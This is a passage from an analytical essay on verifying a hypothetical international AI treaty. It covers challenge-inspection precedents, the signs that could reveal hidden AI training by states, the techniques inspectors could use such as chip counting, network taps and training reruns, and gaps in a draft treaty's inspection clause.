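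No government requested a challenge inspection after the accusations against Iran, Syria, Sudan, or Russia (over Novichok and over Ukraine). If governments requested one in half of such cases, the chance of seeing no request in all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they did so in a tenth of cases, it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The absence of requests is therefore much more likely if governments rarely make them. This calculation is rough, because the same few governments made most of the accusations, so the cases are not independent. A challenge inspection was also the wrong tool for Ukraine.

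Two treaty parties are known to have kept undeclared chemical weapons while the right to request a challenge inspection was available. Syria did so from 2013. Libya joined in 2004 and hid some of its mustard-gas shells until 2011, when the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi declared them. In both countries a change of government, not an inspection, revealed the weapons. Masterson suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led Assad to think he could keep and use chemical weapons without much risk. That is plausible but unproven. Assad was fighting for survival and continued even after American missile strikes in 2017, so he might have ignored a challenge inspection as well.

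Despite these failures, the right may have deterred some governments, since any that gave up the idea of cheating would have left no weapons to find. Records from inside governments would be better evidence. The new Syrian authorities may hold papers showing whether Assad's officials ever discussed challenge inspections, and whether they moved or dispersed weapons because of them. If they took expensive precautions, the right was at least making cheating harder. If they never mentioned challenge inspections, Masterson's suggestion would look much stronger. American files from 2002 could show what the "candidates" for inspection were and why officials dropped them. If later intelligence cleared the suspects, it was reasonable not to request an inspection. If officials still believed the charges but feared a quarrel or finding nothing, other governments had good reason to think the right would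 stay unused.

A first request could also help show whether other suspected states had thought an inspection unlikely. If one of them then corrected its declarations or asked for private talks, that could be a coincidence, but if several did so within months, they had probably not expected an inspection before.

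## Grounds for suspecting undeclared AI training

Governments that held back from requesting chemical weapons inspections seem mainly to have feared finding nothing. A government that requested an inspection for secret AI training would run the same risk. It might also have less evidence, because computation leaves no residue in the soil and a data centre can look like many other large buildings.

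No treaty yet limits AI training. Suppose that one forbids training runs above a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and requires a licence for runs above a lower number. A state would break it by carrying out a forbidden run, or by carrying out a smaller one without the licence it needs. It could hide the run in three ways:

- A hidden data centre. The state never reports the site.
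- Secret use of a declared data centre. Inspectors know the building, but the state conceals what some of the chips are doing.
- Many small sites. The state divides one run among several places, each of which may be too small to need reporting.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues make a similar division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but count scattered chips together with hidden data centres. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever method is least likely to be detected. If other states would find 80% of hidden data centres but only 20% of secret runs in declared ones, a well-informed cheat faces a 20% risk of detection.

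### How large a hidden site would be

Take a site with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, which is about the top speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they work at 40% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they deliver:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), developers used about 10^25 FLOP to train the most powerful systems of 2024. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months for a decade. The hidden site could therefore have produced a leading model in 2024 but probably not in 2026.

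A training run on 10,000 AI chips needs about 10 to 15 megawatts (MW), according to three estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 MW for 100,000, which implies 13 MW for 10,000. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has 200,000 chips and a planned grid supply of 300 MW, so 10,000 of its chips would need 15 MW. A site with newer chips, which do more work per watt, could carry out the same run with less power.

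A load of 10 to 15 MW is small by industry standards. A data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, will have 20 halls of 5 MW each, and the hidden site would need only two or three such halls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The hidden site would use at most a fifth of that average. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch.

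The treaty's limit makes a large difference to how much there is to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements whose outright bans start at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a 100-day run that just reached each limit would need:

| Limit | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290–430 MW |

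A state could break the lowest limit with equipment that fits in three shipping containers, but it would need a site larger than Colossus to break the highest limit in the same time.

### Construction, power and heat

Observers have their best view of a data centre during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the stages analysts can follow, from clearing the ground to installing the cooling equipment. Most projects take 18 to 30 months. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

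Images can also contradict what an operator claims. In April 2025 the company building the Ajman site announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

In both cases the observers already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres at unknown locations, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. A warehouse can have the same footprint, and often only the trucks and loading bays around it distinguish it from a data centre. The Federation's report also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, several times the size of the hidden one.

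Cooling equipment is more distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd. A 1 MW site could use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

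They also cite a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is encouraging for large sites, but it does not show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag across a whole country.

Infrared sensors could detect the heat from data centres. Wasil and colleagues consider this method especially promising because heat is hard to mask. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm areas 3.5 metres across, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research. Heat alone may not identify a data centre, because factories also give off heat.

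A training site also draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. A foreign intelligence service would also struggle to obtain electricity records, since the suspected state's own utilities hold them. It could estimate the load from the equipment outside, but only roughly. The research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the power of large AI sites from satellite images and permits, put Colossus at between about 200 and 500 MW.

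Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, so that evidence missing from one may appear in the other. This helps when a state has concealed the evidence in only one of them, but it does little to rule out innocent facilities such as cryptocurrency mines, which have the same cooling equipment, steady load and heat. Together, these three signs show that a building probably contains a great many computers, but not that the computers are training AI.

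### Chips, money and people

Purchases of AI chips can distinguish a training site from a cryptocurrency mine. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million such chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced, and the hidden site needs 1% of those.

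Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the data centres that Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts chips and the other measures capacity. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, so small ones are more likely to be missing from the database.

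Customs records could show that a country has imported more chips than its declared sites can use. This may have an innocent explanation, such as resellers holding stock or small cloud companies and universities using the chips. Smugglers may also be evading export controls for profit, without intending to violate the treaty. If the suspected state rents computers abroad, its own import records would not reveal the training run. The inspectors would then have to visit another country, whose government may not know about the run.

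Payments are weaker evidence, because paying for a secret data centre looks much like paying for an ordinary one. Wasil and colleagues describe how a bank's report of suspicious payments in the early 2010s led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The scheme was detected because a bank outside it saw the payments. A government that pays through its own agencies may leave no record with an outside bank, although payments could still help connect a front company with a particular building.

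Training a leading model has so far taken many people. Developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres. If a few dozen well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, a foreign intelligence service might notice. But they might be working for a company that keeps its research secret for commercial reasons, or for a government on military work that the treaty allows. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over much of the work of developing models, leaving fewer people to watch.

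An insider can reveal what the chips are computing, which satellites cannot. Rewards may encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and it awarded a total of $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Such a programme is harder to run inside a state that controls its citizens' communications. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of whistleblowers unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An insider may also be mistaken or have a grudge, and a government that quotes an insider in its inspection request may reveal that person's identity.

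### Secret use and scattered sites

The signs differ in value among the three kinds of violation:

| Sign | Hidden data centre | Secret use of a declared one | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Good if large | None | Poor |
| Power and heat | Good above about 10 MW, but ambiguous | Poor | Poor |
| Chip purchases and customs gaps | Good, but may not reveal the place | None | Fair |
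| Money flows | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Staff movements | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Whistleblowers | Good if anyone talks | The best sign available | Good if anyone knows the whole plan |

Undeclared training in a declared data centre changes almost nothing that an outsider can see, because the building, chips and power supply are already there for legitimate work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can learn the broad shape of each other's investments in computers and power by observing from outside, but not reliably what the computers do. The traffic that would reveal a training run passes between chips inside the building.

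A state might reveal undeclared training by using a model that seems too capable for the training it has declared. But its researchers may have found a better training method, and if the state keeps the model secret, other states cannot compare its capabilities with the declared training. Apart from an insider's account, the best evidence of undeclared training would come from instruments inside the data centre.

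Splitting training across several sites leaves less evidence at each one, though more in total. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and two such sites would have as many chips as the worked example. With ten sites of 1,000 chips, each would need 1 to 1.5 MW, no more than a large hospital might use. The state would still have to buy all 10,000 chips and staff every site, and any of those staff could reveal the training.

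A request is also harder to write when each site is legal by itself. Inspectors who visit one of the ten sites may find a modest computer room that the treaty does not require the state to report. The requesting state would need evidence that connects the sites, such as a common buyer or an insider's account of the whole plan.

Cloud providers can help detect undeclared training by companies that rent computers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to detect developers who split up their work to stay below a regulatory limit. The method would be of little use against a state that owned the computers or controlled the provider.

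### Estimates of how well outsiders could find a hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest estimates of how detectability varies with a site's size. They judge that sites with 10,000 H100s or more are "mostly detectable", chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to conceal them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state does try to conceal its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The million or so untraced chips set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

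The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, as the paper acknowledges, so the figure is more likely to understate than overstate what outsiders can detect. The estimate for concealed sites is much less certain, but it matters more because a state that is breaking a treaty will normally try to hide its sites.

Baker and colleagues put more trust in tracking chips from the factory to the end of their lives, and in whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, than in searching for buildings. They treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. They still see some value in these weaker methods, because a state that goes to great lengths to avoid satellites has to involve more contractors, who may talk. Scher and Thiergart also prefer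 tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centres if a treaty took effect today, but could after about five years of serious effort. That forecast depends mostly on equipment inside cooperating data centres, so it gives little reason to expect that states could detect hidden ones.

None of these studies estimates the probability that outsiders would detect a hidden cluster. The chain of exposure used an invented figure of 50% for this first step, in which somebody becomes suspicious. That figure could be too low for an unconcealed site well above 10 MW, and it is almost certainly too high for a concealed site of 1 MW.

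If states could track every new chip from the factory, outsiders would mainly have to find undeclared chips that a state already had when it joined the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to matter most at the beginning of the treaty. Hidden chips also fall behind newer ones, though better algorithms can make up for some of the difference.

### Why the signs are getting fainter

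Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, then after three years a state could match the result of the 10,000-chip run with 1,250 chips and less than 2 MW. Satellites can probably pick out the original site, but the smaller one would resemble a supermarket. A state could shrink the site further by letting the run take longer.

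Better methods of training across distant sites have a similar effect, because they let a state use several small buildings instead of one large one. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that scattered training will become almost as efficient as training in one place. Inspectors would then have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

The treaty's parties could lower the limit, but it would then cover many more innocent sites. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the size of a site with 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses with comparable power use in the United States alone. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of ability, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

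### Combinations that could justify a request

A search across a whole country produces many false alarms, even if each test is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 50,000 buildings large enough for the 10,000-chip site and that one of them contains it. Satellite images flag that building and 1% of the others, or about 500. Power data then rule out nine-tenths of those 500, leaving 50. Each of the remaining 51 buildings has a 2% chance of being the hidden site. If chip purchase records then fit the right building and two of the others, the chance for each of those three rises to one in three.

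This assumes that the country has a hidden site. If the chance of that is one in five, the final figure falls to about 9%. When blocking a justified inspection is nine times as harmful as allowing an abusive one, a request should go ahead if the chance that it is justified is above 10%. The satellite and power evidence alone would leave that chance far below 10%, and adding the chip trail would bring it close.

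The strongest realistic case for suspecting a hidden data centre would combine an unreported building that has the cooling and power of a large computer with separate evidence that AI chips went there. An insider's account could replace the evidence about chips if it contained details that others could check. Physical signs alone would justify a request for clarification, or further monitoring if the requesting state did not want to warn the suspect.

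A request to inspect scattered sites would need evidence of purchases and of a link between the sites. It should probably name several sites at once, because inspecting one would warn whoever runs the others.

Suspicion of a declared data centre would usually have to begin with a human source. An insider who could name the hall, the dates and the people involved would give inspectors something to test. A second source, such as a sign that the site used far more power than its reported work required, would make the account more credible. Applying the test-ban treaty's requirement for technical evidence would therefore exclude most of these inspection requests.

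## What inspectors could establish at a data centre

At Turquzabad, inspectors found uranium particles even though Iran had emptied the warehouse and scraped the ground. Inspectors at a data centre would have no such particles to look for, because the record of a computation is data on the machines that did it, and the operator can delete that data.

Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that overwriting a group of AI servers with random data takes tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. The five days a state can have before a chemical inspection would be ample time to do this, and even a rule giving inspectors access within 24 hours would leave time to wipe the machines.

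A cheat would want to keep the model's weights, which are easy to carry. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a wallet. If inspectors could not search people, as they cannot under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an engineer could walk out with the entire product of a forbidden training run.

### What lasts

The building, its power supply and its cooling equipment are hard to remove in five days. Purchase records also survive, because suppliers and banks keep copies elsewhere. The operator can erase weights, logs and the contents of memory before the inspectors arrive. Fragments of data might survive in parts of solid-state drives that ordinary overwriting does not reach, but the operator could shred the drives.

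Chips and network cables fall in between. The 10,000-chip site considered earlier would hold 1,250 servers at eight chips per server, a common arrangement. A state could truck them away, but inspectors or cameras might record the trucks, and the empty hall would still have far more power and cooling than a warehouse needs.

Inspectors can therefore learn much more about what a site could do than about what it did:

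| Check | Are AI chips there? | How many? | Could they train a large model? | Did they? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking and counting | Yes | Yes | Sets an upper limit | No | Usable now |
| Serial numbers and sales records | Yes | Yes, and may show that some are missing | No | No | Usable now, but records have gaps |
| Power, cooling and wiring | Suggests it | Roughly | Yes | No | Usable now |
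| Interviews and the operator's records | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usable now |
| Network taps and hashes | No | No | No | Yes, if they work as planned | Design stage; only at sites equipped beforehand |
| Reruns of training steps | No | No | No | Only for training the operator declares | Research prototypes; need saved records |
| Power meters and compute accounting | No | Roughly | No | May reveal unexplained use | Unsolved problems; only at sites equipped beforehand |

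### Counting chips and tracing cables

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, and could install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors would also note serial numbers and compare them with the manufacturers' sales records. This could identify the front company or smuggler that supplied a hidden site, or show that chips are missing from declared sites. If a state has bought 100,000 chips but can show inspectors only 90,000, it has to explain where the other 10,000 are.

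Somebody has to keep records of chip ownership up to date as chips change hands. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips, using identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips bought before the checks began would be harder to trace.

Inspectors can also use the number of chips to estimate the most computing a site could have done. About 290 chips would need 100 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit considered earlier. A site with 100 chips that opened 100 days ago therefore cannot have broken that limit unless it worked with other sites. Inspectors can clear a small, new site by counting its chips, but a count cannot show that a large site broke the treaty.

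Wiring helps show whether the chips could have worked together. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so a big run normally needs fast links between thousands of them. Answering users' questions needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a rule based on this difference, such as requiring chips to sit in groups of 128 with fast links inside each group and only slow ones leading out. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. At a hidden site, however, the operator could unplug the fast links before inspectors arrived.

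Inspectors would also need to know that they had seen the whole building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a facility with its design during construction. In a data centre, this could reveal a room the operator intended for undeclared chips.

### Testing the operator's story

If nobody installed monitoring equipment beforehand, the inspectors' best evidence of past use comes from staff and from the operator's account. Interviews need no new technology, and large groups of people struggle to tell a false story consistently. But a government can ensure that few people know the truth, and it can send the rest home, as D.I.R.E. did.

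Some cover stories are easy to test. If the operator claims to have been mining cryptocurrency, inspectors can ask for the results, which they can check quickly and with near certainty. If it claims to have run weather simulations, it can hand over two saved stages of one, and inspectors can rerun the simulation from the first to check that it produces the second. An operator with no results from months of heavy electricity use would look suspicious. But it could say that it had deleted its customers' work to protect their privacy, as some honest companies would have done.

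### Committing to a record in advance

Several researchers want to solve the problem of deletion by making the operator commit to its records with cryptographic hashes while the computers are still running. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. An inspectorate that holds the hash can therefore recognise the original data later without having seen it before.

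Cankaya's system would work as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It calculates a hash for each block of data that passes.
2. The hashes travel to the inspectorate through an optical fibre. A splitter gives the inspected state an identical copy, so it can check that the tap is sending nothing else.
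3. The inspected state keeps the original data, with a list of what it claims each block to be.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state must enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers on its own premises.
5. These computers check that the data match the hashes. They then rerun the computation and compare the result with the record.
6. Only a brief verdict leaves the sealed computers.

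Under this system, wiping the machines no longer helps a state hide a violation. The inspectorate already holds hashes of the data, so the state fails the check if it has deleted the data or replaced it with other data, which would produce different hashes. Short notice also matters less, because the hashes predate the inspection request.

The inspectorate would not need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records conceals a violation, and every check that lands on one exposes it, then the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

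1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors check 300 records at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% are false, and a 26% chance if 0.1% are. These figures hardly depend on the size of the data centre. Suppose a declared site has 200,000 H100s, and its operator secretly uses 1% of them for 100 days. Those chips would deliver about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^24, and inspectors would probably detect the run with 300 checks. If the operator used 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would probably miss the run, but it would stay below the limit.

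Parts of the system already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya considers fast hashing hardware a mostly solved research problem, though he knows of no commercial product. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a tap that rival governments could both rely on. Engineers still have to build the whole system and let experts try to defeat it. The design would not find undeclared computers, which the paper puts outside its scope.

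Training is harder to monitor this way than ordinary use of a model. When a model answers a question, the text crosses the outer link, where the tap can record it. During training, most of the traffic passes between the chips, so the inspectorate would have to put its boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster internal links. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would probably have to record only samples. In their view, showing from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program is also an unsolved problem.

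A cheat might also send data around the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya does not think defenders can block such channels completely, but he thinks keeping them below about a kilobit per second is much more achievable. At that speed, moving the two-terabyte model out would take about 500 years. Someone could carry it out on a drive in minutes, so the system also needs guards or cameras to watch who touches the machines.

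### Rerunning the training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To test a claimed training run, inspectors would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random and load the earlier one. They would then repeat the training steps with the same code and data, and check whether this produced the later one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what is technically feasible, classes this method as still requiring research and development.

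A rerun may not match the original exactly, even if the operator was honest, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *OVIG* (2026) proposes accepting small differences, up to a limit that researchers set by experiment. Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible if the operator records the hardware, the software versions and how it divided up the work. His demonstration used a model with four billion weights that was producing text, so it does not show whether an exact match is possible for a large training run. If inspectors have to accept some difference, an operator could hide a small amount of cheating within it.

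*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another research system, which combines hashes with reruns of selected steps inside a protected part of a processor. It is meant for customers checking a company that adapts AI models for them. Rival governments would find it harder than these customers to trust the processor. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type.

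A cheat could also forge the records. It could join checkpoints from different training runs and present them as one run. Rerunning randomly chosen segments would rarely catch the join, so inspectors would need a test that takes less computing and could be applied to every pair of consecutive checkpoints. The cheat could also write "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a random starting point and a random order of training data, which would make a forgery much harder to prepare. That rule cannot cover methods in which the model generates its own training data as it learns, because nobody can fix the order beforehand. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences.

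Reruns also test only the training that the operator declares. To find undeclared training, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the most the site could have done, a method researchers call compute accounting. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days provide 24 million chip-hours, and electricity meters could confirm that the chips were running. If the declared work needed only 18 million chip-hours, the other six million could have supplied nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training.

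A gap between the work a site's chips could have done and the work its operator declared might have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical capacity, depending on the task and how well its software is written. An honest but inefficient operator could therefore appear to be hiding work, while a dishonest one could close the gap by inflating its declared work, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice. This comparison works best when a violation would use a large share of the site's capacity.

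### Protecting weights, customers and military work

A single data centre may hold valuable model weights, customers' private data and military work. Inspectors who only count chips need to see little of this. The host can turn off the screens, as it would under managed access at a chemical site, and a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. The visit still reveals how much computing power the state has and where it is. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

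Checking what a data centre is used for is much riskier, because the sealed computers would have to process the secrets themselves. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and they would release a verdict only if they agreed. Nuclear inspectors have struggled for decades with the lack of an accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness. This design avoids that problem because neither side would need to trust the other's machines.

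The inspectorate's computer might still leak secrets through the timing or brightness of its signals. The inspected state could therefore pass every message through its own relay, which would send it on as a fresh signal at an irregular time. A copy would go back to the inspectorate's computer, which could check that the relay had not altered the message. Even then, the computer could leak a single bit through a deliberate error, so the two sides would have to agree how many errors to tolerate. Cankaya thinks the sealed area could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

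Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a mathematical statement about secret data without revealing the data, could remove the need for sealed computers. But they are still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, it took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and the model was being used, not trained.

A brief verdict protects secrets but makes it difficult to tell why a check failed. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. A cheat could blame any failed check on a fault, but an inspectorate that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then making more intrusive checks on the part in doubt and, if necessary, temporarily pausing the computers. Each step would expose more of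 the operator's work, so the parties would have to agree on the order beforehand.

Military work may be the hardest to include, for political reasons more than technical ones. If a treaty exempted it, a state could cheat by calling a forbidden training run military. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that a treaty may have to cover even very sensitive military and intelligence uses, and they look for methods that would keep those uses secret. A defence ministry would still have to allow a computer chosen by a rival to process its data, and no technical test can show that it would agree.

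### When the hidden site has no equipment

One objection to a challenge inspection of a hidden data centre is that it would prove only that the chips exist, because the state will not have installed the inspectorate's taps there. The operator will have wiped the machines and will say that they served ordinary customers, and owning chips does not prove that they were used to train a forbidden model.

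A treaty could make the failure to report a site a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues would require the owners of large AI clusters to declare them. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips at an unreported site could then establish a breach by counting them, without determining what they had been used for. This rule would also make it less risky for a state to request an inspection. A full hall of servers is much harder to remove than a few sealed munitions or a vial of nerve agent, so inspectors who went to the right building would be less likely to find nothing.

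The reply has limits. It does not cover sites too small to report, which a state could link for one large training run. The government may say it did not know that a private company had failed to report the site. If the operator manages to remove the chips, inspectors will find an empty hall, which is not a breach unless the treaty also requires states to report such buildings.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty for failing to report a site, because a cheating government caught with an unreported cluster will admit to a reporting failure and deny the training run. If that penalty were only 1, instead of the 4 in the earlier example, the chance of being caught and punished would have to be 50% instead of 20% to deter cheating. To keep the required chance near 20%, other governments would have to punish a large undeclared cluster almost as severely as a forbidden training run.

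A duty to declare does not help with secret training in a declared data centre, where inspectors would still depend on insiders, or on taps and meters installed before the training began.

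## Proposed AI treaty clauses and whether they would deter

A treaty could make it a violation to hide a large group of AI chips, but inspectors would still have to reach the site in time to count them. Some of the most detailed rules for this are in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also create an inspectorate, the International Superintelligence Agency, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

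*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers challenge inspections in Article X, which it says is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It changes several of the Convention's rules, not always in the inspectors' favour. The draft notes that it was written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of its numbers are guesses.

### Starting an inspection

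Article X allows an inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". It does not restrict the source, so a request could rest on an insider's account, which the test-ban treaty would exclude. The draft does not define "credible", but the standard is still higher than under the Chemical Weapons Convention because the requesting state has to persuade the council before inspectors can set out.

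The draft uses a green-light vote. Under Article III, the Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each has one vote and no veto. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which means eight of 15. Article III requires only "a majority", with at least two-thirds of the members present, so six votes might be enough if only ten members attend.

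Eight votes out of 15 (53%) is a slightly lower hurdle than the test-ban treaty's 30 out of 51 (59%), but a much higher one than the chemical treaty's red-light vote. The draft also allows both states in a dispute to vote, which the two existing treaties forbid, so China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would always have a vote on inspections of their own territory.

Article X sets no deadline for the council's vote, whereas the chemical treaty's council has 12 hours and the test-ban treaty's council has 96. Under Article III, the council must seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours before it votes. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* gives a suspected state five days to explain itself, instead of the chemical treaty's ten, on the grounds that AI changes quickly. It is unclear whether a state must ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. If it must, the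 suspected state could have seven days' warning: five for the explanation, one for the search for consensus and one before access.

The draft is stronger than the Chemical Weapons Convention in that the council can act on analysis by the agency's own staff, so an inspection can begin without a state making an accusation. The draft has no penalty for abusive requests and relies on the vote to stop them.

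### The 24 hours before access

Once the agency calls an inspection, the inspected state must give access within 24 hours, compared with up to 120 hours at an undeclared chemical site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search anyone or any vehicle that leaves. This is stricter than the chemical rules and could stop an engineer from walking out with a model's weights on a drive.

The short deadline would not stop an engineer from sending the model's weights off-site. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and Article X has no rule on cutting or monitoring a site's data links. The operator could also wipe the machines in that time, so the deadline mainly protects the hardware.

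The officials who search departing staff would have to come from the agency or "a signatory Party". The inspected state is itself a party, so it could argue that its own police should do the searching. If the drafters meant other states, those states' embassy staff could reach the site's gates before the inspectors land. The United States might object to either version, because worries about unreasonable searches shaped the exemption for private cars in the chemical weapons treaty.

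Article X has no rules on how long inspectors may stay, which records they may see or how the host may protect unrelated secrets. It only requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information. A host could therefore admit inspectors to the site within 24 hours and then dispute their access to the server hall for weeks.

### Who inspects, and how often

The draft requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors, whereas in chemical weapons inspections the head of the inspectorate chooses the team. A suspected state could therefore block an inspection by rejecting every inspector. The draft asks the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, which suggests that states would approve names in advance, but it does not stop them from removing names after an inspection is requested.

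Drafters could close this gap by freezing the lists when a request arrives and requiring every state to accept most of the agency's inspectors. If the agency had 200 inspectors and each state had to accept at least 150, any two states would have at least 100 in common. Without a minimum, two hostile states might have no inspectors in common. The draft also does not specify who approves the team when the agency's own analysis prompts the inspection and there is no requesting state.

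Qualified inspectors may also be scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If few of these engineers apply to be inspectors, each one that a suspected state rejects is a greater loss.

The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no limit, and the Vienna Document allows three. Governments friendly to a country could not easily use up its 20 inspections on pointless visits, because the council must approve each one. But the limit could matter if a state spread its chips across many sites. About 290 H100s can do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. In groups of no more than 16, they would occupy 19 sites, and visiting each one once would use almost the whole year's allowance.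 To finish in 50 days, the state would need 37 sites. The council can raise the limit by a majority vote. Dividing the chips would not make them legal, because the draft treats linked sites as one cluster.

### Protection for insiders

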